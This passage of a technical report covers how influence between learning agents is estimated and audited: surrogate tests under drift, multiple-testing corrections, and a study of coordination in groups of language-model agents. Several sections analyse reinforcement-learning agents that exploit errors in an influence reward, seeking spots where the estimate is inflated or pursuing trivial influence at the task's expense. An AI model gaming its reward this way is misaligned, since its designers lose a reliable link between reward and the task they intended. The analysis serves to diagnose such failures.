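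To compare sensitivity, Papadopoulos and Psannis planted links of known strength between unconnected agents. With probability c, they replaced the target's action with a copy of the source's previous one. The planted links were much weaker than the link in the discrete example, which is equivalent to c = 0.5 with a target that otherwise tosses a coin. The table gives the percentage of 200 pairs in the social dilemma for which each method found influence. Every detection in the first row is false.

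| c | Ordinary shuffling, all rounds | Ordinary shuffling, after round 8,000 | Conditioning on training time | Shuffling within blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 15.5 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 26.5 | 21.0 | 39.5 |
| 0.04 | 100 | 48.5 | 58.0 | 82.5 |
| 0.08 | 100 | 82.0 | 98.0 | 100 |

At c = 0.04, block shuffling found 82.5 per cent of the links and conditioning found 58.0 per cent. The gap was similar in the coordination game, where they found 89.0 and 61.0 per cent. Ordinary shuffling over whole runs detected every planted link, but it also reported a link every time there was none, so its detections are not evidence of a link.

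Discarding the exploration period is easy to explain, but it removes two-thirds of each run. The agents also vary least in the remaining third. The source's actions had an average entropy of 0.081 bits there, compared with 0.420 bits over the whole run, so a link with the same c carries less information. The lower detection rates therefore reflect weaker influence in those rounds as well as less data.

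*Differencing*, a standard way to remove trends, replaces each value with its change from the previous one. It brought the false-positive rate down to 5.0 per cent in 200 pairs. But the result then describes how changes in the source's actions predict changes in the target's, rather than how the actions themselves are related. Some information is also lost, because a change of zero could mean two 0s in a row or two 1s. Differencing makes more sense for a random walk, which adds an independent random step to its last position each time. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) shuffles the walks' positions to measure how badly ordinary shuffling fails, and shuffles their individual steps as a valid comparison.

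The simpler method of subtracting a local average does not remove the trend if the investigator then converts the results back into 0s and 1s. Every 1 is above the average and every 0 is below it, so the conversion restores the original series.

Ignoring small estimates would be simpler than analysing only the late rounds, but it would miss more genuine links. False positives in the social dilemma reached 0.0179 bits, and a cutoff high enough to remove them all would also have removed 21.7 per cent of the genuine links between agents that played together. Analysing only the late rounds missed 7 of 600 such links, or about 1 per cent.

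### Where block shuffling fails

In the main comparison, each social dilemma run had only one learner, playing against an agent that never contributed. When Papadopoulos and Psannis put four learners in each run, every remedy's false-positive rate exceeded the nominal 5 per cent, at 8.20 per cent for analysing late rounds only, 9.80 for block shuffling and 20.25 for conditioning on training time. Only 43.7 per cent of the late series in these runs passed the stationarity test. The original results for the two games differed more because of the number of learners than because of the games' rules.

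Block shuffling can also hide real influence if that influence is slow. Suppose the target gradually plays 1 more often over thousands of rounds because the source does. Shuffling within short blocks preserves the source's gradual change, so the surrogates predict the target about as well as the real record does, and the test detects no influence.

The researchers saw this effect when they added agents that ignored everything they observed but reduced their cooperation on the learners' exploration schedule. Nothing could influence these agents, but they could influence the learners, who saw how many agents had cooperated. Analysing only the late rounds detected this influence in 57.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 43.2 per cent for block shuffling. The unresponsive agents in a game could not influence one another, so any influence detected between them was a false positive. Ordinary shuffling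 over whole runs gave false positives in every such pair, compared with 6.7 per cent for block shuffling and 3.5 per cent for late rounds alone.

When drift is fast compared with the blocks, block shuffling has the opposite problem and gives too many false positives. The rate was 31.75 per cent in artificial sequences whose probability of a 1 moved by an average of 0.197 within each block. Choosing a block length therefore requires some idea of how quickly the agents change. The exploration schedule provides this if exploration is the main source of drift, but an outsider with a single log may not know the schedule.

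### Pooling runs at the same stage of training

An investigator who can repeat training many times can avoid mixing stages of learning by pooling data from the same round across runs, as Wollstadt and colleagues do with brain recordings. Pairing the source from one run with the target from another at the same round gives surrogates that preserve both agents' drift.

In *Assessing coupling dynamics from an ensemble of time series*, Gómez-Herrero, Wu and colleagues (2010) developed a nearest-neighbour version of this approach. They simulated a chain of three processes 50 times, with the strength of influence rising and falling over 1,500 steps in each run. They recovered these changes by searching for neighbours across the runs, but found no significant influence when they estimated it separately in each run and averaged the results.

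With learning agents, Papadopoulos and Psannis found influence in 1 of 30 unconnected pairs in the social dilemma, using 50 runs for each test, and in 2 of 30 in the coordination game, using 30 runs. Pooling over time in the same runs gave false positive rates of 100 and 99.3 per cent. The new method's rates are compatible with 5 per cent, but 30 tests in each game are too few to show whether it is better than block shuffling. It also needs more computation, because each test requires dozens of training runs.

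The size of the estimate is also unreliable with so few runs. The plug-in bias formula gives an excess of about 0.029 bits for 50 triples while the agents are still exploring freely, and averaging over rounds doesn't remove it. The surrogates have a similar bias, so the test still works. Wollstadt and colleagues also pooled neighbouring moments and still needed a lot of data. In simulations with a true delay of 45 milliseconds, their estimate was within 5 per cent of the true value with 10,000 data points, but was 48 milliseconds with 5,000 and 54 with 500.

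The runs must all repeat the same process. Wollstadt and colleagues warn that learning during an experiment can make later repetitions differ from earlier ones, and suggest checking for this by comparing the mean and variance of the first and second halves. Successive games within one training run are therefore unsuitable, because the agents keep learning between them. The investigator has to restart training for each run.

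Agents in different runs may be at different stages of learning in the same round, or may have learned different habits. Papadopoulos and Psannis trained learners with identical settings 100 times, and the mutual information between what a learner observed and what it did ranged from zero to 0.918 bits. Suppose that both agents settle on playing 1 with probability 0.9 in half the runs and 0.1 in the other half, and no longer respond to each other. The source's action is then evidence of which habit the pair learned in that run, and the transfer entropy across runs is 0.091 bits. Surrogates made by pairing agents from different runs lack this connection, so the test wrongly reports influence. Checking the method on agents that never met can't reveal this error, because such agents can't develop a shared habit.

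### Freezing the policies before measuring

An investigator who controls the training software can avoid drift more directly by saving the agents at a chosen round, switching off learning, and letting them play on with a constant exploration rate. The frozen agents can then generate as long a log as the investigator needs, and ordinary shuffling becomes valid again if nothing else in the environment is drifting. Agents with memory may need time to settle, so the investigator may still have to discard the first steps of each new run.

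Papadopoulos and Psannis suggest runs with frozen policies as one way to test whether continued learning causes the remaining false positives in the coordination game, but they didn't try this. When they measured agents produced by simulated evolution, they used all 5,000 rounds of each run, because those agents' policies were fixed and there was no exploration period to discard.

The result applies only to the chosen stage of training and the chosen exploration rate. Suppose the source picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the target has learned to always copy it but still explores by acting at random in some rounds. If it acts at random in 50 per cent of rounds, it copies with probability 0.75 and the transfer entropy is 0.189 bits, as in the discrete example. At 2 per cent, it copies with probability 0.99 and the transfer entropy is 0.919 bits, although the target has learned nothing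 new. Estimates from different saved stages are therefore comparable only if the exploration rate is the same or the investigator reports how it differs.

Freezing the target also removes any influence that works through learning. If the source punishes the target for playing 1, the target's next action may hardly change, but after a thousand rounds the target may have learned to play 0. A frozen target can't learn this, so the effect won't appear in the log. To measure this kind of influence, the investigator has to train the target several times with different source behaviour and compare the resulting policies.

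## How does estimation error change what influence-rewarded agents learn?

An agent that is rewarded for influence learns from the estimate, whatever its true influence may be. Jaques and colleagues give the agent a weighted sum of task reward and influence. With the weight of the task reward set to 1, the reward at each step is

r = e + βĉ

where e is the task reward, ĉ is the estimated influence and β is its weight. The estimate has three parts:

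ĉ = c(s, a) + b(s, a) + n

Here c is the true influence of action a in situation s, b is the systematic error, and n is zero-mean noise redrawn at every step.

### Which errors change the best policy

If b is the same everywhere and every episode has T steps, the error adds Tβb to the total reward of every policy. The ranking of policies stays the same, so the same policy is still best.

This no longer holds if the agents can end an episode early. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Lee and Han, 2025) uses a task in which two agents must push a box to a wall. Success earns a reward of 100 and ends the episode. Each step of delay reduces the value of future rewards by 1 per cent, so the agents lose 1 by waiting one step. With the influence weight of 5 used for this task, a constant error above 0.2 per step would more than make up for that loss, and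 the agents would gain by standing near the wall and waiting.

Multiplying every estimate by the same factor has the same effect as changing β. An agent rewarded only for influence would behave as before, but an agent that also receives a task reward would trade the two rewards off differently.

Noise in the reward averages out, so it doesn't change the best policy, but it makes that policy harder to find. In the discrete example, the version of the reward that uses only the action the target happened to take has a standard deviation of 0.69 bits. If two actions differ in true influence by 0.1 bits, the agent has to try each about 380 times to estimate that difference with a standard error of 0.05 bits. Even so, in a random search over settings, this noisy version gave the best result in one of the two games that Jaques and colleagues used. They report that the choice of measure made little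 difference.

To the agent, the random variation between trained models is a systematic error rather than noise in this sense. If a model happens to learn too high an estimate for one situation, the agent gets that estimate on every visit until the model changes.

### An action that only looks influential

Suppose an agent can go left or right. On the left, the target copies it with probability 0.75, as in the discrete example. On the right, the target ignores it, but the agent's model has little data from there and predicts copying with probability 0.85. The weight β is 1.

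| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| True influence (bits) | 0.189 | 0 |
| Estimated influence (bits) | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Total with true influence | 1.189 | 0.900 |
| Total with estimated influence | 1.189 | 1.290 |

The agent learns to go right, where it gets less task reward and has no influence. Any weight above about 0.5 on the estimated influence produces this choice, though no positive weight on the true influence could.

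In general, the choice flips when the weighted difference between the two errors exceeds the true gap between the actions. *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems* (Suau, He and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for agents that train in separate simulators. Each simulator has a network that predicts how the rest of the system affects the agent's surroundings. Two such networks lead to the same best policy if switching between them changes each action's long-run value by at most Δ and the best action's value is always more than 2Δ above the second-best's.

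The same reasoning works for an influence reward. If the error never exceeds b in either direction, it changes an action's value by at most Hβb over H steps, so it can't change which of two actions ranks higher if their values differ by more than 2Hβb. In the simulators, errors change the simulated events and therefore compound. Suau and colleagues' bound grows with H(H + 1)/2, which is 5,050 for 100 steps.

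Estimates that are right on average can still mislead an agent that picks the situation with the highest estimate. Suppose the agent can choose among ten situations, each with a true influence of 0.189 bits, and estimates each influence from 100 triples with a standard error of 0.069 bits. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.30 bits, even after bias correction, and this overestimate grows with the number of situations.

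### The agent chooses its own training data

Going right also gives the model new data. The target there copies only half the time, so the predicted probability falls as the model trains on the target's real responses. The agent goes back to the left once the prediction drops below about 0.8, because the error is then too small to affect its choice. This happens well before the estimate is correct, while the estimated influence is still 0.289 bits.

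Underestimates can last much longer. If the model wrongly predicted no response on the left, the agent might never go there and so never collect the data needed to correct the prediction. The usual remedy is some random exploration.

Rare actions are especially prone to error because the model has little data on them. Suppose the target plays 1 with probability 0.75 whatever the source does, and the source plays 1 on 99 per cent of steps. The model correctly predicts the target's response to a 1, but wrongly predicts that after a 0 the target would play 1 with probability 0.25. The influence formula then gives the source about 0.77 bits for playing 0, although its true influence is zero.

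More data does not always improve the estimate. If a hidden signal drives both agents, more observations reinforce the false conclusion that one influences the other. If the target agent is also learning, the model may be fitted to a policy the target no longer follows.

An agent that keeps moving to where data are scarce behaves much like one rewarded for novelty, which can be useful. In one StarCraft scenario, Park and colleagues found that their prediction model's error and the agents' win rate both rose during training. They suggest that prediction error can act as a form of curiosity. But they also think the error probably rose because the agents were meeting more varied situations, which better players would do anyway. The two trends alone can't establish whether the error improved play or better play raised the error.

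### Why the visibility rule rewards staying close

When agents use learned models, Jaques and colleagues reward them for influencing another agent only while that agent is in view. They thought this might encourage agents to stay close to one another, which they considered reasonable because people also seek company.

Estimation error strengthens this incentive, because errors about an unresponsive target can only raise the influence estimate. A constant error would be harmless if it entered the reward on every step, but here it enters only when the agent is near other agents.

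Suppose the target plays 0 or 1 at random, but the model predicts that it will copy the source with probability 0.6. This small error produces an influence estimate of 0.029 bits, or 0.020 nats. If the influence reward is measured in nats and given the weight of 2.521 that worked best for learned models in the game Harvest, the agent would get 0.05 for each step beside the target. An apple is worth 1, so the agent would get about as much reward from 20 steps beside a target it doesn't influence as from one apple.

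However, an agent can stay close to its target even without estimation error. Jaques and colleagues describe work by Guckelsberger and colleagues on game opponents that maximise their influence over the player's next state. Those opponents calculated influence analytically in simple grid worlds, and they also tended to just stay near the player. To find out whether estimation error is the cause, an investigator could query the target's policy at the moments when the agent stays close.

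### Real influence that does no good

A perfect estimator would lead the agent in the two-action example to choose left again, but it would not make the agent's influence useful. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that Jaques and colleagues reward influence whether or not it benefits anyone. An agent can even increase its true influence by acting erratically.

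Jaques and colleagues tested their influence reward in a small game where one agent is trapped in a box and another can either release it or eat apples. Agents without the reward never opened the box, while agents with it opened the box in 88 per cent of runs. This was helpful because the other agent started out trapped. The same reward could also encourage an agent to shut a free one in a box, since that would change its behaviour too.

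Park and colleagues rewarded agents for changing features of the environment, such as an enemy's health. When the reward gave weight to features that are easy to change, such as the positions of the agents' own team, the agents tended to pursue influence over those features and neglect the task. Better estimates would not have helped, because the influence was real, though trivial.

Estimation error and a poorly chosen reward need different remedies. If querying the target's policy reveals less influence than the agent was rewarded for, the estimator needs improving. If the influence matches the reward but the task is still going badly, the reward is measuring the wrong thing.

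Jaques and colleagues argue that messages are safer than actions in this respect. The receiver learns only from task reward and is free to ignore the sender, so it should respond only to messages that help it. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more also received more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in the game Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument, but another possible explanation is that better-trained agents both get more reward and make more use of messages. The researchers add that senders might not stay honest if they met each receiver only once. The argument also doesn't address estimation error, since a sender could still be rewarded for influence it never had on the receiver.

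### The training results of Jaques and colleagues

In Cleanup, agents must clean a river before apples can grow. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick them too quickly. Jaques and colleagues raised the influence weight gradually during training. For each method, they reported results for the best settings from a random search, with five random seeds. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training.

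| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agents, no influence reward | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier best method | 275 | 750 |
| Influence reward with policy access | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence reward for messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence reward with learned models | 392 | 588 |

The earlier method penalised unequal rewards and required agents to see what the others earned. Each version of the influence reward beat standard agents in both games, but none beat the earlier method in both.

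The last row and the policy-access row come from versions that differ in much more than accuracy, so the gap between the rows doesn't measure the damage from estimation error. The versions differ in the timing of the influence, the number of influencers and the visibility rule. The search also chose different influence weights for them (0.146 and 0.620 in Cleanup, 0.224 and 2.521 in Harvest) and different measures of divergence. With learned models, the weight took more than five times as long to reach its full value in Harvest as in Cleanup, but with policy access it took equally long in both.

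Even the comparison with agents that had a prediction model but no influence reward doesn't isolate the reward's effect. In Cleanup, the best setting with the reward put more than 11 times as much weight on learning to predict others as the best setting without it, so part of the improvement could come from the extra prediction training.

The researchers excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because these runs score well with one fewer agent depleting the apples. They also checked the top five settings instead of only the best, and weighted the group's reward by how equally the agents shared it. The influence reward kept its advantage in both checks.

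Independent replications in these two games are hard to find. Later researchers have mostly compared the reward with their own methods, on other tasks. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that it did worse than their method in every game they tried. Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, also found that it did worse than theirs. Such comparisons usually favour the method the researchers know best.

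### How later rewards handle error

Wang and colleagues reward an agent for influence on another agent's next state. At each step the influence term is

log [ p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) ]

where agent 1 is the source and s₂′ is the state that the target actually reached. Both probabilities are estimates, but the outcome is real, and this makes the reward harder to fool. Like the held-out gain, it usually averages below zero when a model wrongly expects an unresponsive target to copy the source. The check works only if the model hasn't already trained on the outcome it is scoring. The log ratio is also noisier, but noise does less harm than a persistent overestimate.

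Wang and colleagues' second reward filters out useless influence. It is the target's expected future reward minus the average of that value over the source's possible states and actions. This adds another quantity to estimate. Fayad and Ibrahim tested both rewards, with ten runs each. When two agents had to push a heavy box together, the filtered version averaged 135.84 and the unfiltered one 75.09, a difference of about two standard errors. In a task with locked rooms, the filtered version did worse, with a success rate of 34 per cent compared with 46 per cent for the unfiltered one.

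Du and colleagues reward an agent for being in a situation where it could influence others, whichever action it then takes. They train a network to predict the other agents' next states and apply MINE, the critic-based estimator, to its predictions for randomly chosen actions. Even a perfect critic can therefore recover only the influence implied by the prediction network, and it would overestimate influence if that network were overconfident. Of the influence weights they tested between 0 and 0.5, 0.01 worked best. At that weight, neither errors nor useless influence can easily outweigh the task reward.

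### A robot rewarded for being influenced

*Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang, Croft and Burke, 2024) uses transfer entropy as a reward, but in the opposite direction. The robot is rewarded when its partner's past affects the robot's own actions, on the idea that a responsive robot is easier for people to understand.

The robot and its partner approach each other in a corridor, each with a private instruction to meet or pass. The robot keeps a table of values for its three possible moves, given its own recent positions and its partner's. The reward is the entropy of the robot's policy without the partner's history minus its entropy with that history. To get the policy without the history, Jiang and colleagues average the values over all possible partner histories and convert the averages into probabilities.

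This step can make the estimate show influence where there is none. Suppose the robot always goes left, with a value of 10 for left and 0 for the other moves, but only one in a hundred possible partner histories has ever occurred. If the entries for the other histories are still zero, the average value of going left is 0.1. The policy without the history then looks almost random, with an entropy of 1.58 bits, while the robot's actual policy has almost zero entropy. The estimated transfer entropy is therefore about 1.58 bits, even though the robot ignores its partner.

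In simulation, pairs with the same goal succeeded 63.50 per cent of the time without the reward, 76.97 per cent when one agent had it and 91.72 per cent when both did. In competition, an agent with the reward won only 36.62 per cent of games against one without it. In a virtual version, 26 people did better with the rewarded agent whether their goals matched or conflicted. With a physical robot and ten people, the benefit remained when goals matched. When goals conflicted, people did moderately better against a robot that was penalised for being influenced.

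The reward changed behaviour, but the results don't show that it did so through influence. If the influence estimate also rewards a robot for acting predictably, people would find that robot easier to coordinate with and easier to beat, whether or not it responded to them.

### When the reward amplifies its own estimate

Park and colleagues use a learned model to predict how much a joint action will change each feature of the environment, then subtract the average predicted change when one agent acts at random. They do this for each agent in turn and add up the results. To decide which features matter, they record changes, rounded to two decimal places, over 100,000 episodes and give more weight to features whose changes vary little. With that much data, the weights should have little counting error, but the influence estimate still depends on the learned model.

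The reward then multiplies each feature's current influence by a running total of its past influence, which decays by 1 per cent per step. Multiplying by past influence is meant to keep a team working on the same target, but it also magnifies errors. If the estimated influence on a feature stays at 0.05 per step, the running total approaches 5 and the reward before weighting approaches 0.25. If the estimate is 0.10, the reward approaches 1, so doubling the estimate quadruples the reward.

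*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses predicted changes in the environment, but it takes the absolute difference between the changes predicted for the actual action and for the alternatives. Errors in opposite directions then can't cancel, so an action with no effect can still earn a reward.

### What happens when researchers make the estimator worse

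The direct test would be to degrade the influence estimate on purpose and see what the agents learn, but published experiments only approximate this.

Du and colleagues replaced the random actions in their influence calculation with actions from stored experience, and performance fell in a chase game with five agents. They conclude that random actions give more accurate estimates, but they didn't compare either version with the true influence. The replacement also changes the quantity being estimated, because average influence depends on how often the source takes each action.

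Fayad and Ibrahim compared estimates with true values during training in a navigation task with six agents. The bias was fairly small, and separate networks for each teammate became more accurate than a single shared one. But they define influence as the gap between teammates' current and target values, rather than as a change in action probabilities, and their comparison doesn't show how accuracy relates to final performance.

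The most informative experiment is by Suau and colleagues, although they used their networks' influence predictions in a simulator, not as a reward. Agents did badly when the networks were untrained, so some accuracy was necessary. The researchers retrained the networks every 100,000, 500,000, 1 million or 4 million steps, in training runs of 4 million. With 25 traffic lights, the networks needed retraining at least every million steps. With 25 warehouse robots, training the networks once at the start was enough, even though their predictions were highly inaccurate by the end, and retraining them every 100,000 steps made the robots perform worse.

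Suau and colleagues suggest that an outdated but stable prediction gives agents something consistent to learn from, while frequent updates make them adapt to their teammates' temporary mistakes. An influence reward may involve the same trade-off, but it also rewards agents for finding places where the estimate is too high, a problem the simulators don't have.

Centralized training would allow a direct test of how estimation error affects learning, because researchers could compute the exact influence from the target's policy and add errors of a chosen kind and size. Keeping the network, the timing and the influence weight the same, they could compare a constant error, fresh noise and an overestimate limited to a few situations, and count how often the agents go to those situations.

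## How far can an audit rely on an influence estimate?

An influence audit is an outside check on whether one agent influences another and how strongly. An estimate that is good enough for one conclusion may be useless for another, so the auditor should decide on the claim before choosing the evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Errors that threaten it most |
|---|---|---|
| Some influence exists | A test against surrogates that differ from the real data only in having no influence | Drift, hidden common causes, many tests at once |
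| One agent influences more than another | A confidence interval for the difference between the two estimates | Unequal bias, sources that behave differently |
| Influence exceeds a limit | A lower confidence bound above the limit | Upward bias, picking out the largest estimate |
| There is no influence | An upper confidence bound below a stated tolerance | Too little data, influence of a kind the method can't detect |

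Comparisons between agents are easy to get wrong. In the discrete example, two targets that respond identically can have true transfer entropies of 0.189 and 0.070 bits because one source plays 1 half the time and the other plays it 90 per cent of the time. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, warn of this problem with a related family of measures and suggest dividing by the target's entropy, among other remedies. Here, that division only raises 0.070 to 0.079. With 100 triples per pair, the two estimates also differ by only about 1.4 standard errors. One pair may well pass a significance test while the other fails, but that doesn't show that their transfer entropies differ.

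An auditor can claim that influence exceeds a limit if the estimate's lower confidence bound is above that limit. For example, a bias-corrected estimate of 0.189 bits from 100 triples, with a standard error of 0.069, has a 95 per cent lower bound of about 0.075 bits. This supports a claim that influence exceeds 0.05 bits, but not that it exceeds 0.1. If the auditor picked this pair of agents because it had the largest estimate, the bound is too high, and the auditor should measure the pair again on new data. For long messages, McAllester and Stratos's result also limits any guaranteed lower bound to about 2 ln N nats, where N is the number of samples.

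### Ninety tests at once

Ten agents form 90 directed pairs. If no agent influences any other, tests at the 5 per cent level will flag 4.5 pairs on average. If the tests were independent, the audit would flag at least one pair with probability 0.99. Even with no influence, the largest of 90 independent estimates averages 0.073 bits when each uses one past step and 100 triples, about five times the average for a single pair.

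The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value of at most 0.05/90, or 0.00056. This keeps the probability of even one false positive below 5 per cent, however the tests depend on each other. But the smallest p-value that 200 surrogates can give is 1/201, or 0.005, so no pair could pass, however strong its influence. The correction needs at least 1,799 surrogates per pair. That is easy with counting, but TENDE takes about 20 minutes to estimate both directions between two agents, so 1,800 runs for each of the 45 pairings would take about three years on one graphics processor.

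An auditor can avoid most of this computation by making surrogates of the whole dataset and recording only the largest of the 90 estimates from each. A pair passes if its real estimate is higher than 95 per cent of these maxima. Two hundred surrogates are enough, but pairs with a large bias will produce most of the maxima, which makes weaker links elsewhere harder to find. For discrete data, the auditor can instead use the chi-squared formula, which gives small p-values without surrogates. With 100 triples, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for the discrete example from 0.043 to 0.108 bits, and the true link still passes about nine times in ten.

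*False-discovery control* limits the average share of false positives among the reported links. This is a weaker guarantee than preventing any false positive, but it lets the auditor find more links. In Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05k/90, and reports the first k pairs. If the auditor reports 20 links, about one may be false.

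The threshold for the ninth pair is 0.005, just above 1/201. Two hundred surrogates can therefore be enough, but only if at least nine pairs beat all of their surrogates, so a single strong link would go unreported. The procedure's guarantee also covers only independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, and tests of pairs that share an agent may not meet either condition. A version that allows any kind of dependence divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/90, about 5.1, so at least 46 pairs would have to beat all of their surrogates.

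None of these corrections can fix a test that uses the wrong surrogates. When agents are still learning, ordinary shuffling can flag nearly every unconnected pair as connected, and with enough surrogates the p-values would be small enough to remain significant after any correction.

### Why finding nothing proves little

A test that finds no influence may have had too little data. By the log-likelihood theory of Barnett and Bossomaier, 100 triples with one past step give a single test at the 5 per cent level an 80 per cent chance of detecting an influence of 0.07 bits. This is about the influence on a target that copies the source 65 per cent of the time, and one audit in five would miss it. With the Bonferroni correction for 90 pairs, the influence that can be detected with the same 80 per cent chance rises to 0.15 bits, or copying about 73 per cent of the time.

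Both figures are inversely proportional to the amount of data, so with 1,000 triples they fall to 0.007 and 0.015 bits. *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs* (2025) proves a similar result for its own measure of dependence. If this measure shrinks faster than 1/n as the sample size n grows, no valid test can reliably detect the dependence.

An upper confidence bound is more informative than a test that fails to detect influence. Suppose the estimate from 100 triples is 0.014 bits, the average estimate when there is no influence. The 95 per cent upper bound is still about 0.06 bits. An auditor can therefore conclude that influence is below some tolerance, but never that it is zero.

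The bound covers only the kind of influence that the method measures. For example, if a target's action is the exclusive-or of two other agents' actions, testing each source separately misses both influences. Testing every two sources together would find them, but for ten agents this adds 360 tests to the 90 single-source tests.

### A theorem about continuous data

With continuous data, even testing whether influence exists requires an assumption that the data can't confirm. Transfer entropy is zero exactly when the target's next action is independent of the source's past, given the target's own past. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved that if a test's false-positive rate is at most 5 per cent for every continuous distribution in which this kind of independence holds, the test has at most a 5 per cent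 chance of detecting any dependence, whatever the sample size.

Information can be hidden in the distant decimals of a continuous number. In the continuous example, where the target follows the source, someone could alter those decimals in the target's past so that they encode the source's last value. The target's own past would then contain everything the source could add, so the transfer entropy would be zero. An auditor who knew the code could read it, but there are endless possible codes, and averaged over all of them the decimals look like ordinary noise. Any test that detects the influence in the original data must therefore falsely report influence in at least some of the coded versions.

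Real agents are unlikely to behave like this. The tests in earlier sections can still be useful despite the theorem, but their 5 per cent error rate depends on ruling out some processes in advance. Shah and Peters assume independent samples, which an auditor could get by taking one triple from each of many separate runs. Testing is no easier with the steps of a single log, which are not independent.

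Several kinds of knowledge restore the power to detect influence:

- **The target's past is discrete.** The auditor can run an ordinary test of independence for each possible history and combine the results. Discrete actions are not enough if the history includes a continuous position.
- **The auditor knows how the source chooses.** If the source's policy and everything it saw are available, the auditor can condition on what it saw and draw new actions from the policy to make valid surrogates. This requires access to the source rather than the target.
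- **Behaviour changes smoothly.** *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) assumes a limit on how fast the distribution of one variable can change with the conditioning variable. The auditor can then shuffle the source's actions among moments when the target's past was similar, much like shuffling within blocks of training time. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (2020) also needs smoothness to calculate how strong a dependence must be before a test can find it.
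- **Regressions predict both agents well.** This is the basis of Shah and Peters' own test, the *generalised covariance measure*.

For that test, the auditor predicts both the source's action and the target's next action from the target's past. The test multiplies the two prediction errors at each step and checks whether the products average zero. The false-positive rate approaches 5 per cent as the data grow if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n and some mild conditions hold. In the continuous example, 100 triples would put the average product about 5.8 standard errors from zero.

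Because the test averages the products, it misses influence that changes sign. If a target copies the source after playing 1 and does the opposite after playing 0, the products cancel. Testing the prediction errors for any kind of dependence would catch this, but it can also find a link between variables that don't affect each other. In an example from Shah and Peters, two such variables both become more erratic when a third is large, so their prediction errors tend to be large at the same time.

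### Stating what the audit could have found

An auditor can measure a procedure's sensitivity by planting links between agents that never met, as Papadopoulos and Psannis did, and running the whole audit on the altered data, including the correction for multiple tests. The audit's *detection limit* is the smallest share of copied actions, c, that it detects in, say, 80 per cent of cases.

For a target that otherwise plays 0 or 1 at random, the formula above gives a predicted limit of about c = 0.31 for a single test with 100 triples, and about 0.10 with 1,000. The auditor can check such predictions by planting links in the agents' real behaviour, where actions may be rare or the log may contain drift. Because the detection rate is also an estimate, the auditor would have to plant 59 links independently and find all of them to be 95 per cent confident that the audit finds at least 95 per cent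 of such links.

A detection limit applies only to links like the planted ones. If the auditor plants immediate copying, the test doesn't show whether the audit would detect delayed responses or influence that requires two sources. Running the audit on the same pairs without planted links shows how often it gives false alarms.

### Audits of language-model groups

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether groups of language-model agents coordinate in ways that no single member's behaviour reveals. Ten agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group, and were told only whether the sum was too high or too low. The main experiment used GPT-4.1, with 200 groups for each of three prompts. The first prompt gave only the rules, the second added a persona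 for each agent, and the third kept the personas and also told agents to think about what the others might do.

The method, *information decomposition*, splits the information that several sources provide about an outcome into parts. Information is *unique* if only one source provides it, *redundant* if several sources each provide it, and *synergistic* if only the sources together provide it. In the exclusive-or example, all the information is synergistic.

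One of Riedl's scores asks whether the group's error predicts its own next value better than the members do:

S = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xₖ; V′)

V is the group's error in one round, V′ is its error in the next, and Xₖ is agent k's deviation from an equal share of the target. A positive score suggests synergy, but a negative score is inconclusive because the sum subtracts redundant information once for every agent that has it. Neither result shows that one particular agent influenced another.

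Riedl sorted each variable into two bins and smoothed the counts to reduce bias. Unsmoothed counts from a short game would bias this score downward, unlike transfer entropy, because the formula adds one biased term and subtracts ten. The net bias is about −0.32 bits for 20 transitions. For the main baseline, Riedl shuffled short blocks of rounds, usually 200 times per group, and subtracted the median shuffled score from the real one. Removing a linear time trend from the agents' guesses reduced the median corrected score from 0.187 to 0.073, so shared trends accounted for much of the apparent coordination.

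Only about 3.5 per cent of groups had a p-value below 0.05 on this score, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. But when Riedl combined the p-values of all groups with Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln p, the joint p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. Many slightly low p-values can together produce such a result. If all 600 groups had a p-value of exactly 0.25, the joint result would be about as extreme, though no single group would be significant. A joint test can support a claim about groups in general, but an auditor couldn't use it to identify which groups are coordinating.

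Groups of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had nearly the same share of significant results, 3.3 per cent, but their joint p-value was 1. If the shuffled data accurately represented groups without coordination, a p-value so close to 1 would be as surprising as one close to 0. Redundancy in the real groups may explain the high value, because it lowers their scores and shuffling partly destroys it.

About 32 per cent of groups were individually significant on another score, which measures synergy between pairs of agents. With three bins instead of two, the overall conclusion for each prompt depended on which baseline was used. The table gives the p-values for synergy above the baseline.

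| Prompt | After removing a linear time trend | After removing the behaviour of simple simulated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Personas | 0.0000032 | 0.896 |
| Personas and thinking about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

The simulated agents do not coordinate and follow the feedback by always guessing the middle of the remaining range. Riedl considers them the stricter baseline and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. That may be right, but an auditor who used only one baseline would have reached opposite conclusions about every prompt depending on which one it was.

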